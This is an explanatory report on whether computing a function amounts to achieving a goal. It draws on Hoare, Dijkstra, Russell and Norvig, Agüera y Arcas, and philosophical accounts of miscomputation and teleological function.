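# Is computing a function the same as achieving a goal?

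## What do computing a function and having a goal mean?

Computing a function means producing, for each input, the output that a fixed rule assigns to it. Achieving a goal means bringing about a state of affairs that counts as success. Mathematicians and computer scientists study computing, while philosophers, biologists and the engineers who build control systems and robots have done most of the work on goals. Both descriptions often fit the same thing. For example, a sorting program computes a function from lists to ordered lists, and the people who run it want an ordered list. Whether the two descriptions mean the same thing depends a lot on how the words are defined, and "function" has more than one meaning. The recurring examples below are a sorting program, a pocket calculator and a thermostat.

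### Functions, algorithms and machines

In mathematics, a function is a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input. *Computing Functions & Boehm-Jacopini* (Rapaport, 2010), an email exchange from a course on the philosophy of computer science, gives the usual formal definition: a set of ordered pairs in which no two pairs have the same first member. The sorting function, for example, pairs every list of numbers with its sorted version, such as 3, 1, 2 with 1, 2, 3. Such a set takes no time, uses no power and cannot malfunction, since a given pair either belongs to it or does not.

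An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from the input to the output. Computer scientists still have no agreed definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, but Donald Knuth's 1973 list of features is a good guide. An algorithm stops after finitely many steps. Each step is precise, and simple enough that a person with pencil and paper could carry it out exactly. An algorithm may have inputs and may have outputs. A classic example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. You divide the first number by the second and keep the remainder. If the remainder is not zero, the second number replaces the first, the remainder replaces the second, and you divide again. When the remainder is zero, the last number you divided by is the answer. For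 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, and the answer is 6.

A function can usually be computed by many different algorithms. A program can sort a list by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining item, or by cutting the list in half, sorting each half and merging the results. Both methods give the same output for every input, but merging is much faster on long lists. Some functions have no algorithm. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s led to the best-known example, the function that takes any program and input and outputs whether the program will ever stop.

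Algorithms are still abstract. A program is an algorithm written in a programming language, and a process is what happens when a particular computer runs the program. Only the process is a physical event. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the computation it carries out, and the mathematical theory of computation leaves that relation aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computation in Physical Systems*.

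A simple account of it, which Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, sets out, asks for a mapping from physical states to abstract ones under which the physical changes mirror the abstract steps. In symbols, with *G* for the mapping, *o* for a physical operation and *p* for the matching abstract one:

*G*(*o*(*a*, *b*)) = *p*(*G*(*a*), *G*(*b*))

In a calculator's adding circuit, *a* and *b* are patterns of voltage, and a mapping assigns a number to each pattern. For the circuit to compute addition, the number assigned to its output must be the sum of the numbers assigned to *a* and *b*. Philosophers dispute whether having such a mapping is enough, because almost anything could count as a computer if the rules for choosing a mapping are loose enough.

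A specification defines which outputs are acceptable for each input. Turner's example is the definition of the greatest common divisor of *x* and *y* as the largest number *z* that divides both. A program is correct by this standard if any *z* it produces from *x* and *y* meets the definition. A program that never produced anything would pass, so in practice people also require it to stop with an answer. A specification leaves the method open, and it may leave part of the output open too. If a school wants its pupils listed by surname and has two Smiths, either Smith may come first, so programs that compute different functions can meet the same specification.

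Turner adds that the definition alone is only mathematics. It becomes a specification when someone makes it the standard a program must meet, so that a mismatch counts against the program. Suppose instead that someone found the same program on a scrap of paper, ran it a few times and guessed that it computed greatest common divisors. They would be treating the definition as a theory of what the program does, and a mismatch would count against their guess.

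### What a thing is for

Biologists and engineers also use "function" to mean what a thing is for. The function of the heart, for example, is to pump blood. Philosophers call this sense teleological, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. *Function* (Krohs, 2023) traces it to the medieval Latin *functio*, the exercise of a public office, and holds that it shares only the word's historical roots with the mathematical sense. Someone can fail to meet the expectations of an office and still hold it. Similarly, a diseased heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping, but it falls short of a norm, and no such norm applies to a mathematical function, which is a set of ordered pairs.

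People do confuse mathematical functions with purposes. Rapaport's exchange with Bill Duncan began when Duncan, who had written on the difference between hardware and software, proposed that computing hardware has "computational functions". Duncan meant function in the sense that a hammer's function is to drive nails, even while it lies in the toolbox. He wondered whether a well-known theorem about the structure of programs described such functions. Rapaport answered that this confused purpose with the mathematical notion of a function, and Duncan agreed that he meant purpose. On Rapaport's view, an algorithm has a purpose, because people design it to solve a particular problem, but it is not itself a purpose.

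Programmers use "function" in a third sense, for a named piece of code, which need not compute a mathematical function. TU Delft's *Application*, a textbook section on programming, describes a "function" that returns a random whole number between 1 and *N*, so the same input can produce different outputs. From here on, "function" alone means the input-output rule, and "teleological function" means what a thing is for.

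Once the two senses run together, the identity of computing with achieving a goal seems to need no argument. The slip, in reconstruction, goes like this:

1. A sorting program computes a function.
2. The function of a thing is what it is for.
3. What a thing is for is its goal.
4. So a sorting program that computes its function achieves its goal.

Line 1 concerns ordered pairs and line 2 concerns purposes, so line 4 follows only if "function" means both at once. If a bug makes a program drop the last item of every list before sorting the rest, the program still computes a function perfectly, but it is one that nobody wanted, which pairs 3, 1, 2 with 1, 3. A calculator used as a paperweight serves a purpose without computing anything. These examples don't prove the conclusion false, but supporting it would take a better argument.

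Line 3 is also doubtful. Tugby's *Teleology*, a short book on the metaphysics of ends and goals, explores a theory on which a thing performs a function exactly when it contributes to a goal of some larger system. For example, a thermostat contains a bimetallic strip, which bends with heat because its two metals expand by different amounts. The strip has the teleological function of gauging temperature, while the goal of keeping the room at a steady temperature belongs to the thermostat as a whole.

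Some definitions of "algorithm" can also make computing a function seem the same as achieving a goal, because they include a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Rapaport's definition of an algorithm "for executor E to accomplish goal G", which must end with G accomplished, and Robin Hill's, on which an algorithm accomplishes "a given purpose". By those definitions, every successful run achieves a goal, but it remains open whose goal it is and whether the machine shares it. Knuth's five features of an algorithm, by contrast, do not include a goal.

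### Goals as target sets

The simplest definition of a goal is a target set, the set of states or outcomes that count as success. Let *O* be the set of everything that could happen and *T* a subset of *O*. The goal is achieved if what happens is in *T*. For a thermostat set to 20 degrees, *T* might contain every room state with a temperature between 19 and 21 degrees. This definition is exact and assumes nothing about minds.

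In ordinary speech, "goal" usually means more than this. Someone whose goal is to learn Spanish presumably *wants* to speak it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* describes a standard view on which all action derives from intentional action, and many philosophers have taken an intention to consist of a desire for an end and a belief about how to reach it. A target set contains neither a desire nor a belief, and writers on teleology often don't require them for a goal either. Tugby counts the reader as a goal-directed system, and arguably the thermostats and snake plants in the reader's home, but denies that scientists who talk this way take all such systems to be purposeful agents.

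The learner also makes an effort, giving up evenings that could have gone to something else, whereas luck can put an outcome in a target set without anyone making an effort. The learner also persists, finding another class when the first one closes. This persistence has to be directed towards the end. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance of its nest. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Its movements persist, but they no longer lead to a plugged nest.

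It is possible to have a goal and fail to achieve it. A language learner who never gets past the present tense still had the goal of learning the language. Failure is possible only if some possible outcome lies outside the target set, so a "goal" that every outcome satisfies would not really be a goal.

### Policies, outcomes and agents

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of actions, for each situation or history of inputs. Russell and Norvig call nearly the same thing the "agent function", which maps everything a system has perceived so far to an action. They distinguish it from the agent program, which is the implementation that runs on a physical machine. Their standard example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise it moves to the other square.

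An outcome is what happens in the world as a result, and it depends on the surroundings as well as the policy. The vacuum cleaner's policy leaves both squares clean if clean squares stay clean. If dirt keeps arriving, the same policy has a different outcome. Whether an outcome is good depends on how success is measured. Once both squares are clean, the machine keeps moving back and forth between them forever. This does no harm if success means clean squares, but it scores badly if every move loses a point.

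Russell and Norvig measure success by states of the environment, because an agent that graded itself could get a perfect score by deceiving itself. They also warn against measuring the wrong thing. If the owner wants a clean floor but the machine earns points for the amount of dirt it collects, the machine can do best by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

In this report, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings to pursue a goal. People disagree about what a system must do to count as one. Russell and Norvig include anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, and their definition doesn't mention a goal. *Agents and Environments*, from Poole and Mackworth's textbook, includes a worm, a lamp and a corporation among its examples, and *Intelligent Agents*, a set of lecture slides from James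 Madison University, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots.

Philosophers tend to require more of an agent than the textbooks do. On the standard conception, only a being that can act intentionally is an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a weaker definition in 2009, in which an agent is a unified entity that is distinguishable from its environment and does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm. Their definition includes bacteria. It also requires an agent to maintain itself through its own metabolism, so it excludes artificial systems such as thermostats, which are agents by the textbooks' definitions.

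### The three examples

For each example the input, the output and the outcome are as follows, with one target set that a user might have in mind.

| Example | Input | Output | Outcome in the world | A possible target set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting program | A list, such as 3, 1, 2 | The same items in order: 1, 2, 3 | An ordered list in memory or on a screen, where someone can look things up | All situations in which the stored list is in order |
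| Pocket calculator | The keystrokes 2 + 2 = | The numeral 4 on the display | A lit display, and whatever the user does with the answer, such as paying a bill | All situations in which the user has the right sum |
| Thermostat | The temperature at the strip and the setting of the dial | A closed or open heating switch | The temperature of the room over the following hours | All situations in which the room is between 19 and 21 degrees |

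For the sorting program, output and outcome are almost the same, because little can go wrong once the ordered list exists. The calculator is similar if we consider only what it displays. Russell and Norvig use it as their limiting case. They write that one could view it as an agent that chooses to display "4", but that this "would hardly aid our understanding of the calculator". They treat "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. The passage is still in the 2022 edition, as quoted in I2AI's course notes, *Environments & Agents*.

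The thermostat is different because its output is only a switch position, which may or may not bring the room to the right temperature. Its policy might be to close the switch below 19 degrees, open it above 21, and otherwise leave it alone, so the right action at 20 degrees depends on whether the switch was already open or closed. If the boiler has broken down, the thermostat can give the correct output all night while the room gets colder. When the boiler works, the heat eventually reaches the thermostat's strip, so the output changes the next input. A sorting program's output doesn't change the list a user gives it in this way.

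When a system gives an acceptable output for every input, has it thereby achieved a goal, or does achieving a goal take something more?

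## Why would producing a desired output count as achieving a goal?

There is a short argument that it does count. No single text sets out the whole of it, so the version below is a reconstruction:

1. A system achieves a goal when it brings about a state in the target set.
2. For each input, the outputs that a program's users desire form a target set.
3. A correct program produces one of those outputs for every input.
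4. So a correct program achieves a goal every time it runs.
5. In the other direction, a system that reliably achieves a goal turns every starting state into an acceptable one, much as a correct program turns every input into an acceptable output.
6. So computing a function and achieving a goal are the same thing.

Lines 1 to 5 have an exact mathematical version, which holds up well. Line 6 does not follow from it.

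### From goals to functions and back

Let *R*(*x*, *y*) mean that *y* is an acceptable output for the input *x*. A function *f* meets this specification when

*R*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) holds for every input *x*.

For addition, *x* is a pair of numbers, and *R* holds when *y* is their sum.

Goals need a little more, because actions have effects. Let *T*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows when a system takes action *a* in state *s*. (*T* stood for a target set earlier. From here on, the target set is *G*.) A policy *p* gives the action *p*(*s*) in state *s*, and it achieves *G* when

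*T*(*s*, *p*(*s*)) is in *G* for every starting state *s*.

For example, suppose a room can only be cold, comfortable or too warm, its thermostat acts once an hour, and the day is mild. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on if the room is cold and off otherwise. A cold room becomes comfortable after an hour of heating, a room that is too warm becomes comfortable after an hour without it, and a comfortable room stays comfortable. If *G* contains only "comfortable", the policy achieves it from all three starting states.

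The two conditions look alike, and a definition turns one into the other. Let

*h*(*s*) = *T*(*s*, *p*(*s*)),

so that *h* goes straight from the starting state to the state that follows. Then let *R*(*s*, *s*′) hold exactly when *s*′ is in *G*. Now "*p* achieves *G*" and "*h* meets *R*" are the same statement. In the example, *h* assigns "comfortable" to every starting state. The hour doesn't matter here. *T* could cover a whole night, or the whole run of a program, as long as the final state settles whether the system achieved the goal. (In a changing world the system may also have to correct its course along the way, which *h* leaves out.)

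The translation also works in reverse. Suppose that an action simply is the state it leads to, so that *T*(*s*, *a*) = *a*. A calculator is roughly like this if we only care about its display. Treat the input as the starting state and the output as the action, and let the target set for input *s* be

*G*ₛ = all *y* for which *R*(*s*, *y*) holds.

Then *T*(*s*, *f*(*s*)) is *f*(*s*), which is in *G*ₛ exactly when *R*(*s*, *f*(*s*)) holds. So *f* meets its specification exactly when it achieves the target set for every input. Meeting a specification is therefore a special case of achieving a goal, in which the action is itself the outcome, so nothing can go wrong between them. This requires allowing the target set to vary with the starting state.

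### Sorting three cards and adding two numbers

Sometimes it doesn't need to vary. Suppose that cards numbered 1, 2 and 3 lie in a row, and the goal is to have them in order. There are six possible starting orders, and each needs a different rearrangement:

| Starting order | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Leave the cards alone | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | Swap the last two | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | Swap the first two | 1, 2, 3 |
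| 2, 3, 1 | Move the last card to the front | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | Move the first card to the end | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Swap the first and the last | 1, 2, 3 |

One target set, containing only the order 1, 2, 3, covers all six cases. The policy *p* gives a different action in each case, but *h* always gives the same result, so sorting these cards looks trivial if you consider only *h*. The difficulty is all in *p*, which has to match the right rearrangement to each starting order.

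Addition is different, because the right output changes with the input. A display of 4 is right for 2 + 2 and wrong for 2 + 3, so no single set of displays counts as success for both. One solution, as above, is to let the target vary with the input. Everyday goals can also have varying targets, as when a cashier aims to give every customer the right change.

Another solution is to make the question part of the state. Each state then consists of the two numbers to add and the number on the display, and *G* contains every state in which the display shows the right sum. This gives one fixed goal for all inputs, but a calculator with its display stuck at 4 could achieve it by changing every question to 2 + 2. A specification rules this out because it requires the right output for the input the user actually gave. To match the specification, the goal must also require that the question stay the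 same.

A specification for sorting must require the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. If it required only order, a program could satisfy it by overwriting every item with a zero. The target therefore depends on the input and is not the same for all lists.

### Preconditions and post-conditions

Computer scientists worked out much of this by the 1970s, while looking for ways to prove programs correct. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation *P*{*Q*}*R*, which means that if the statement *P* is true before the program *Q* runs, the statement *R* will be true when *Q* finishes. *P* is the precondition, and *R* is now usually called the postcondition.

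Hoare's example divides *x* by *y* using repeated subtraction. The remainder *r* starts at *x* and the quotient *q* starts at 0. While *y* is no larger than *r*, the program subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. For 17 divided by 5, the remainder goes from 17 to 12, 7 and then 2, and the quotient ends at 3. Hoare proves that when the program finishes, *x* = *r* + *y* × *q* and *r* is smaller than *y*.

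The proof requires only that *x* and *y* be non-negative whole numbers, so it covers *y* = 0. In that case the program never finishes, because subtracting 0 leaves the remainder unchanged. The proof is still valid, since Hoare's notation only describes the results of programs that finish. So line 4 of the argument is true only if a "correct" program must also finish.

Hoare writes that the most important property of a program is whether it "accomplishes the intentions of ...". He also says that the most rigorous way to state the purpose of a subroutine, a piece of code that other programs can call, is to say what must be true of the variables before and after it runs. This is close to line 2 of the argument, but it applies only if the user's intentions can be put into statements about variables. Someone who wants a program that is pleasant to use would struggle to express that in such statements.

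Hoare also shows that the result depends on the machine. On a machine that can store only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, the sum 2 + 2 might give no result, or 3, or 0, depending on how its designers dealt with numbers that are too large. A proof of correctness therefore has to include assumptions about the machine, and *T*(*s*, *a*) = *a* is an idealisation even for a calculator.

Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975) made Hoare's scheme stricter by requiring the program to finish. For a program *S* and a post-condition *R*, the "weakest precondition", written wp(*S*, *R*), is the set of all starting states from which *S* is certain to stop in a state that satisfies *R*. If *R* is treated as a goal, these are the states from which the program is certain to achieve it. Dijkstra's *The characterization of semantics* (1976), a chapter of *A Discipline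 of Programming*, illustrates this with a version of Euclid's method played as a game on a piece of cardboard. The board only goes up to 500, so if the greatest common divisor of two numbers is 713, no starting position on the board leads to the right answer.

The weakest precondition lets a programmer work backwards from the goal. Suppose the goal is to set *m* to the larger of *x* and *y*. The post-condition is that *m* equals *x* or *y* and is at least as large as both. Substituting *x* for *m* reduces this to *x* ≥ *y*, so the program should set *m* to *x* when *x* ≥ *y*. By the same reasoning, it should set *m* to *y* when *y* ≥ *x*. At least one of these conditions always holds, so the program is complete. Dijkstra calls this kind of programming a goal-directed activity. *The characterization of semantics* explains that "we want to achieve something with the system", so the goal there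 belongs to the people who design the system.

Dijkstra's rules for weakest preconditions would also make sense to someone planning a journey. If no outcome counts as success, no starting point can guarantee success, which Dijkstra calls the "Law of the Excluded Miracle". Accepting more outcomes never makes success harder to guarantee. A process can guarantee that one of two outcomes will happen without guaranteeing either one, as a coin toss guarantees heads or tails.

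Dijkstra allows programs to be non-deterministic, like the coin toss, so the same input can lead to different steps and even different outputs. One of his programs finds the position of the largest number in a list. Given 7, 3, 7, it may stop at either 7, and either answer achieves the goal. But the program doesn't compute a function from lists to positions, because a function would have to assign one position to each list. The translation from goals to functions still works if we let *h*(*s*) be the set of all states that could follow from *s* and require the whole set to lie inside *G*.

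Researchers in artificial intelligence later treated plans and programs as the same kind of thing. Waldinger's *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously* (1981) offers one method for building either "a plan or computer program" when there is more than one goal. A plan for one goal may interfere with another. For example, sorting three numbers can be split into two goals, putting the first pair in order and putting the last pair in order. In the list 2, 3, 1, the first pair is already in order, but swapping the last pair gives 2, 1, 3, which puts the first pair out of order. Waldinger's strategy is to make a plan that achieves one goal, then modify it until it achieves the other as well.

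### Three claims

The argument at the start of this section runs together three claims of different strengths:

- The descriptive claim: achieving a goal can be described as computing a function.
- The success claim: a system that computes correctly achieves a goal.
- The identity claim: computing a function and achieving a goal are the same thing.

The derivation supports the descriptive claim, but only as a claim about description. Whenever a policy achieves a target set, there is a function *h* that meets the matching specification. But *h* depends on the surroundings as well as the system. The thermostat computes at most *p*, while *h* also depends on the boiler, the radiators and the weather.

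Even *p* may not be something the system computes directly. *Agents and Environments* describes an agent's behaviour as a function of its whole history. For example, an agent buys four dozen rolls if it has fewer than five dozen in stock and the price is below 90% of the average over the last 20 days. Failing that, it buys a dozen if it has fewer than a dozen, and otherwise it buys none. According to the textbook, an agent can't implement a function of its history directly, because it only has access to what it perceives now and what it remembers. This agent would have to keep some record of past prices, and the function describes what it does without describing the inputs it works from.

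The derivation also supports the success claim, provided that the program stops, its output is the outcome people care about, and a goal is nothing more than a target set. The last condition is a substantial assumption, because the mathematics works for any *R*, including specifications that nobody has ever wanted a program to meet. The sorting program that drops the last item of every list perfectly meets the specification "sort everything except the last item". If this counts as achieving a goal, it is a strange goal that the user doesn't have.

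The argument depends mostly on the word "desired". Calling a set of outputs desired makes it something a person would recognise as a goal, and the desire comes from outside the mathematics. Dijkstra's *The characterization of semantics* shows this fairly clearly. It says that to know completely what a program can do, we would need its weakest precondition for every possible post-condition. There are far too many of these to list, and we usually care only about the one the program was designed for. The calculus treats all post-conditions alike, so the choice of one comes from people's intentions.

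Dijkstra's 1975 paper also gives an example of the same event counting as success or failure. In an ordinary program, a loop ends when none of the conditions for continuing is true, which is what the programmer wants. In an operating system, whose processes are supposed to keep running, the same situation is deadlock, which programmers try to avoid. The logic of the loop doesn't determine whether the event is a success or a failure. Users, designers or a history of selection might determine it, and people disagree about which of them can.

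The derivation does not support the identity claim, and the thermostat counts against it. When the boiler breaks down, the thermostat still computes the same *p*, but *T* has changed and the policy no longer achieves *G*. Computing *p* therefore cannot be the same as achieving *G*, because one can continue when the other stops.

A defender of the identity claim could reply that the relevant computation was *h*, and that *h* did change when the boiler broke. This saves the claim, but only by counting the boiler, the pipes and the air in the room as parts of the computation. It also makes some useful statements hard to express, such as a heating engineer's report that the thermostat is working correctly but the room is still cold.

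The output and the outcome are the same only when *T*(*s*, *a*) = *a*. This is probably why the claim that computing a function is the same as achieving a goal looks so plausible for sorting programs and calculators, whose output is nearly the whole outcome.

### Agüera y Arcas on function and purpose

In *What is Intelligence?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2025), who leads a Google research group that studies biologically inspired approaches to computing, makes a much broader case for connecting purpose with computation. His central thesis, as quoted in Closer To Truth's *Agüera y Arcas's Computational Functionalism*, is that the concept of function or purpose is "inherently computational".

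The book begins with the idea that "a function is what it does". Two functions are equivalent if nobody could tell their outputs apart when given the same inputs, whatever mechanism produces them. The main example is an imaginary artificial kidney from the near future, which has a few openings on the outside and a dense network of carbon nanotubes inside, and will work in a human body for a hundred years. It is a kidney because of what it can do "in the right context", and different atoms could have done the same job. Agüera y Arcas says that it passes the "Kidney Turing Test", after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. He extends the same reasoning to hearts, retinas and whole brains, and concludes that a living organism is a composition of functions and so is itself a function.

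The kidney example is a convincing argument that purposes don't depend on materials, but a less convincing one that a purpose is just a relation between inputs and outputs. Besides cleaning the blood, a natural kidney has a certain weight and presses slightly on the organs around it. An artificial kidney could differ in both respects and still pass the test, because the patient needs the clean blood but not the weight. Somebody has to decide which outputs are "desired" before the test can begin, so the test already includes a specification of what a kidney is for.

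Kidneys that don't work raise a similar problem. Interviewed for Crockett's *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Agüera y Arcas contrasted kidneys with rocks. Breaking a rock in two just makes two rocks, but a kidney cut in half stops working. This shows that kidneys have functions and rocks don't, but only in the teleological sense of "function". Half a kidney still does something with whatever flows into it, so if a function is simply what a thing does, half a kidney cannot fail to perform its function. Agüera y Arcas seems happy to combine the two senses. Antikythera's *Origins*, the first chapter of the book's online edition, credits the mathematician John von Neumann with the insight that brains and computers are defined by their function "in both the colloquial and mathematical sense".

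The case also rests on von Neumann's account of how a complex machine could build a copy of itself. One part reads instructions from a tape and assembles the new machine, and another copies the tape so that the new machine has its own. Cells do much the same with DNA, and Agüera y Arcas holds in *Is Life a Form of Computation?* that DNA is literally a program. One of its instructions is to add the amino acid arginine to a protein if the next three letters are CGA. This is good evidence that living things compute when they build and copy themselves. It doesn't show that a finished kidney computes when it filters blood. A mathematical function can describe the filtering, but it can also describe the movement of the planets.

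Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which purposive code seems to arise from randomness. They filled thousands of 64-byte tapes with random bytes. Only seven of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, so about 2.7% of the bytes did anything. The computer repeatedly picked two tapes at random, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves. At first, each interaction carried out only a couple of operations on average, and these usually had no effect. After millions of interactions, programs that copied themselves took over, and each interaction carried out thousands of operations.

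*Origins* calls the resulting code "obviously purposive", because researchers can take it apart and work out what each piece is for, and because an unlucky mutation can break it. Nobody wrote the code or wanted it to copy itself. In the interview with Crockett, Agüera y Arcas said it arose through selection, since only code that propagates itself persists.

Before the self-copying programs took over, a valid instruction would occasionally change a byte. *Origins* calls these changes "arbitrary and purposeless", although the instructions that made them were computing just as much as any later ones. So Agüera y Arcas accepts that computing can happen without a purpose. The book's thesis is that wherever there is a purpose there is computation. This is weaker than the claim that the two are identical, which would also require every computation to have a purpose.

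## What makes one output the desired one?

Let *f* be the function that sorts a whole list and *g* the function that sorts everything except the last item. The faulty sorting program computes *g*, which is a bug only because somebody wanted *f*. A system miscomputes when it fails to produce the output it is supposed to produce. Nothing in the ordered pairs that make up *g* shows that they are wrong, so the standard for correct output must come from somewhere else. Philosophers have looked for that standard in the definition of an algorithm, the machine, its users and the history that produced it.

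### Algorithms with and without a purpose

*What an Algorithm Is* (Hill, 2016) includes a purpose in the definition of an algorithm. Hill's reason is roughly that a prospective user needs to understand the task as well as the instructions. *On the Relation of Computing to the World* (Rapaport, 2015) gives the view as a formula, "To G, do P", where G is a goal and P is a procedure. By Hill's definition, the faulty program does not express an algorithm for sorting, because following its instructions doesn't sort the list.

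Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, thinks that "Do P" is enough. He accepts that commercial programs have purposes, which their specifications express, but people can study a program without considering its purpose. If a program meant to compute *f* computes *g* instead, it is still a perfectly good expression of an algorithm. People can also write a program that has no purpose, such as one that does arbitrary, unrelated arithmetic on its input. Evolution, in an example Rapaport borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, could be an algorithm and could have produced human beings without being an algorithm *for* producing them.

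Whoever carries out the procedure may not know its purpose either. A teaching assistant once told Rapaport to enter numbers in two cells of a spreadsheet, type an equals sign in a third and click on the first two. He did so with no idea that this added the numbers. Another of his stories seems to favour Hill. His wife had opened a restaurant and wrote out instructions for the morning paperwork, but he couldn't follow them without knowing what each task was for. He says this was because the instructions had gaps that a full algorithm would not have.

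In several of Rapaport's examples, the steps of a procedure don't determine which goal it serves or whether it achieves that goal. One method for analysing X-ray data also solves Sudoku puzzles, with a few modifications. A recipe for hollandaise sauce might work on Earth but leave a mess of eggs and oil on the Moon, even if the cook follows the same steps. In an example from the philosopher Michael Rescorla, the user's reading of the numerals changes while the physical surroundings stay the same. A program for greatest common divisors, given the numerals 115 and 20, prints 5, which is correct in base ten. In base 13, the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1, so a user who reads them in base 13 gets a wrong answer from the same procedure.

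These examples are good evidence that nobody can infer the purpose from the procedure alone, since one P can serve two different Gs. Whether "algorithm" should refer to P or to the pair of P and G is largely a matter of definition.

### Machines whose function is to compute

In *Computing Mechanisms*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to turn strings of symbols into other strings by a general rule, which may also take account of the mechanism's internal states. "Function" here is teleological, meaning a purpose. A calculator's function in this sense is to compute certain mathematical functions, such as addition.

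Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, defends a version of this mechanistic account. A mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities produce some phenomenon. The water cycle is a mechanism, but it isn't for anything, so warmer seas can change how it works but can't make it fail. A diseased heart does fail, and similarly, a computer miscomputes when its output conflicts with the mathematical function it is there to compute.

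There are two main theories of where teleological functions come from. On the first, a part's function is what it contributes to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. On the second, a part's function is what earlier parts of the same kind did that explains why the kind still exists. On both theories, hearts have the function of pumping blood.

Coelho Mollo finds a tension between these theories and the nature of computing. Computing is "medium-independent", which means the material doesn't matter as long as it can vary in the right ways. Two ranges of voltage can serve as 0 and 1, and so can the presence and absence of a beer tin. A corkscrew can be metal or plastic, but it isn't medium-independent, because it must be rigid enough to pull a cork. Hearts helped organisms survive because of what their particular material could do. If teleological functions depend on material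 powers like these, it is hard to see how anything could have the function of doing something medium-independent.

One response is that a computer's function is to transform physical quantities according to a rule. Coelho Mollo rejects this because thermometers, cell membranes and simple thermostats would then count as computers. Specifying the quantity, such as voltage in silicon, would exclude them, but then an electronic computer and a hydraulic one could never perform the same computation. Another response is to drop teleological functions, but without them the account could not explain miscomputation.

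Coelho Mollo's own solution starts with a computer's designers, who begin with a blueprint of logic gates and memory that doesn't specify any material, and then choose materials that can carry it out. Their intentions help to give the machine its function, so the function is medium-independent too. Brains have no designers, so for them Coelho Mollo relies on functionalism, the view that a system has a mind because of the pattern of causes and effects among its parts, whatever they are made of. If functionalism is true, this pattern is also what helped organisms with brains to survive, and brains can have the function of computing. The function of a digestive system isn't medium-independent, because it has to break down actual food.

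The solution for designed computers is convincing, but it makes the desired output depend on what designers want. The solution for brains is only as strong as functionalism, as Coelho Mollo acknowledges. The account also implies that a system can have a purpose without computing, since a simple thermostat has a purpose but, on Coelho Mollo's view, doesn't compute.

### Whose mistake is it?

Suppose the faulty sorting program runs on a computer in working order. Dewhurst argues in *Mechanistic miscomputation* that a machine that is physically working correctly cannot miscompute because of somebody else's error, such as a programmer's. On this view, only the programmer made a mistake. If a damaged memory chip had lost the last item, the computer would have miscomputed. The computer has to carry out its program, and the program has to meet the specification, so a wrong output can break one standard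 without breaking the other.

Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, argues that Piccinini-inspired accounts make it hard to describe the computational structure of a malfunctioning system. Suppose a damaged calculator always displays a sum that is one too large. It seems to be computing *x* + *y* + 1, but if its purpose determines what it computes, and its purpose is to add, it is unclear what justifies that description.

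Dewhurst has also tried to do without teleological functions, proposing that a mechanism's function depends on what someone is trying to explain. The heart is a pump in explaining how blood circulates, but it might be a metronome in explaining why a baby's breathing keeps time with its mother's heartbeat. The mechanism's physical structure still limits the functions it can have. For example, an electronic gate that gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes AND if "high" means true. If "high" means false, it computes OR, because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. But nobody can interpret it as a gate that ignores its second input.

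This proposal avoids having to find a purpose in the machine, but it makes error depend on the observer as well. The gate is faulty only relative to somebody's decision about what it should do. The proposal also allows far more things to count as computers, which Piccinini and Coelho Mollo want to avoid.

### Computers as tools

*Information Processing Artifacts* (Anderson, 2019) gives the observer a more active role, as a user. Anderson distinguishes a device's capacity to compute, which depends on its physics, from its function of computing, which people give it. Anderson adapts a theory of artefacts by Hughes to describe such a function in terms of a goal, a plan for using the device, the normal conditions of use and the type of device. The plan is to put the input into the device, let it run and read the output. The device must be a means to the goal when someone follows the plan, and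 some of the people involved must value it for this.

Anderson compares computing with stapling. A stapler can show that it fastens paper by fastening one stack, but one correct answer doesn't show that a device computes a function, just as nobody can test a coin sorter using only pennies. The goal of computing a function is therefore a set of smaller goals, one for each input, much like the target sets *G*ₛ in the previous section. Anderson measures a device's reliability by averaging over them:

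reliability = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here *pᵢ* is the probability that the user gives the device input number *i*, and *rᵢ* is the probability that the device then gives the right output. A NOR gate should output 1 when both inputs are 0, and 0 otherwise. If its output is stuck at 0, it is right for three of the four possible inputs. Its reliability is 75% if the four are equally common, but 100% if the user never enters two zeros. The right outputs also depend on the user's goal. For any list with at least one item, the faulty sorting program has a reliability of zero if the goal is *f* and 100% if the goal is *g*.

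On Anderson's theory, a device computes only while someone is using it to compute. If a calculator is jostled in a bag and its keys happen to enter 2 + 2 =, it displays 4 but hasn't computed anything, even though its circuits do exactly what they would do for someone using it. Anderson admits that this is counterintuitive. The theory does fit how people talk about other tools, since they wouldn't call a fallen tree across a river a bridge until somebody walked over it. But it applies only to artefacts, and Anderson leaves open whether brains compute in some other sense.

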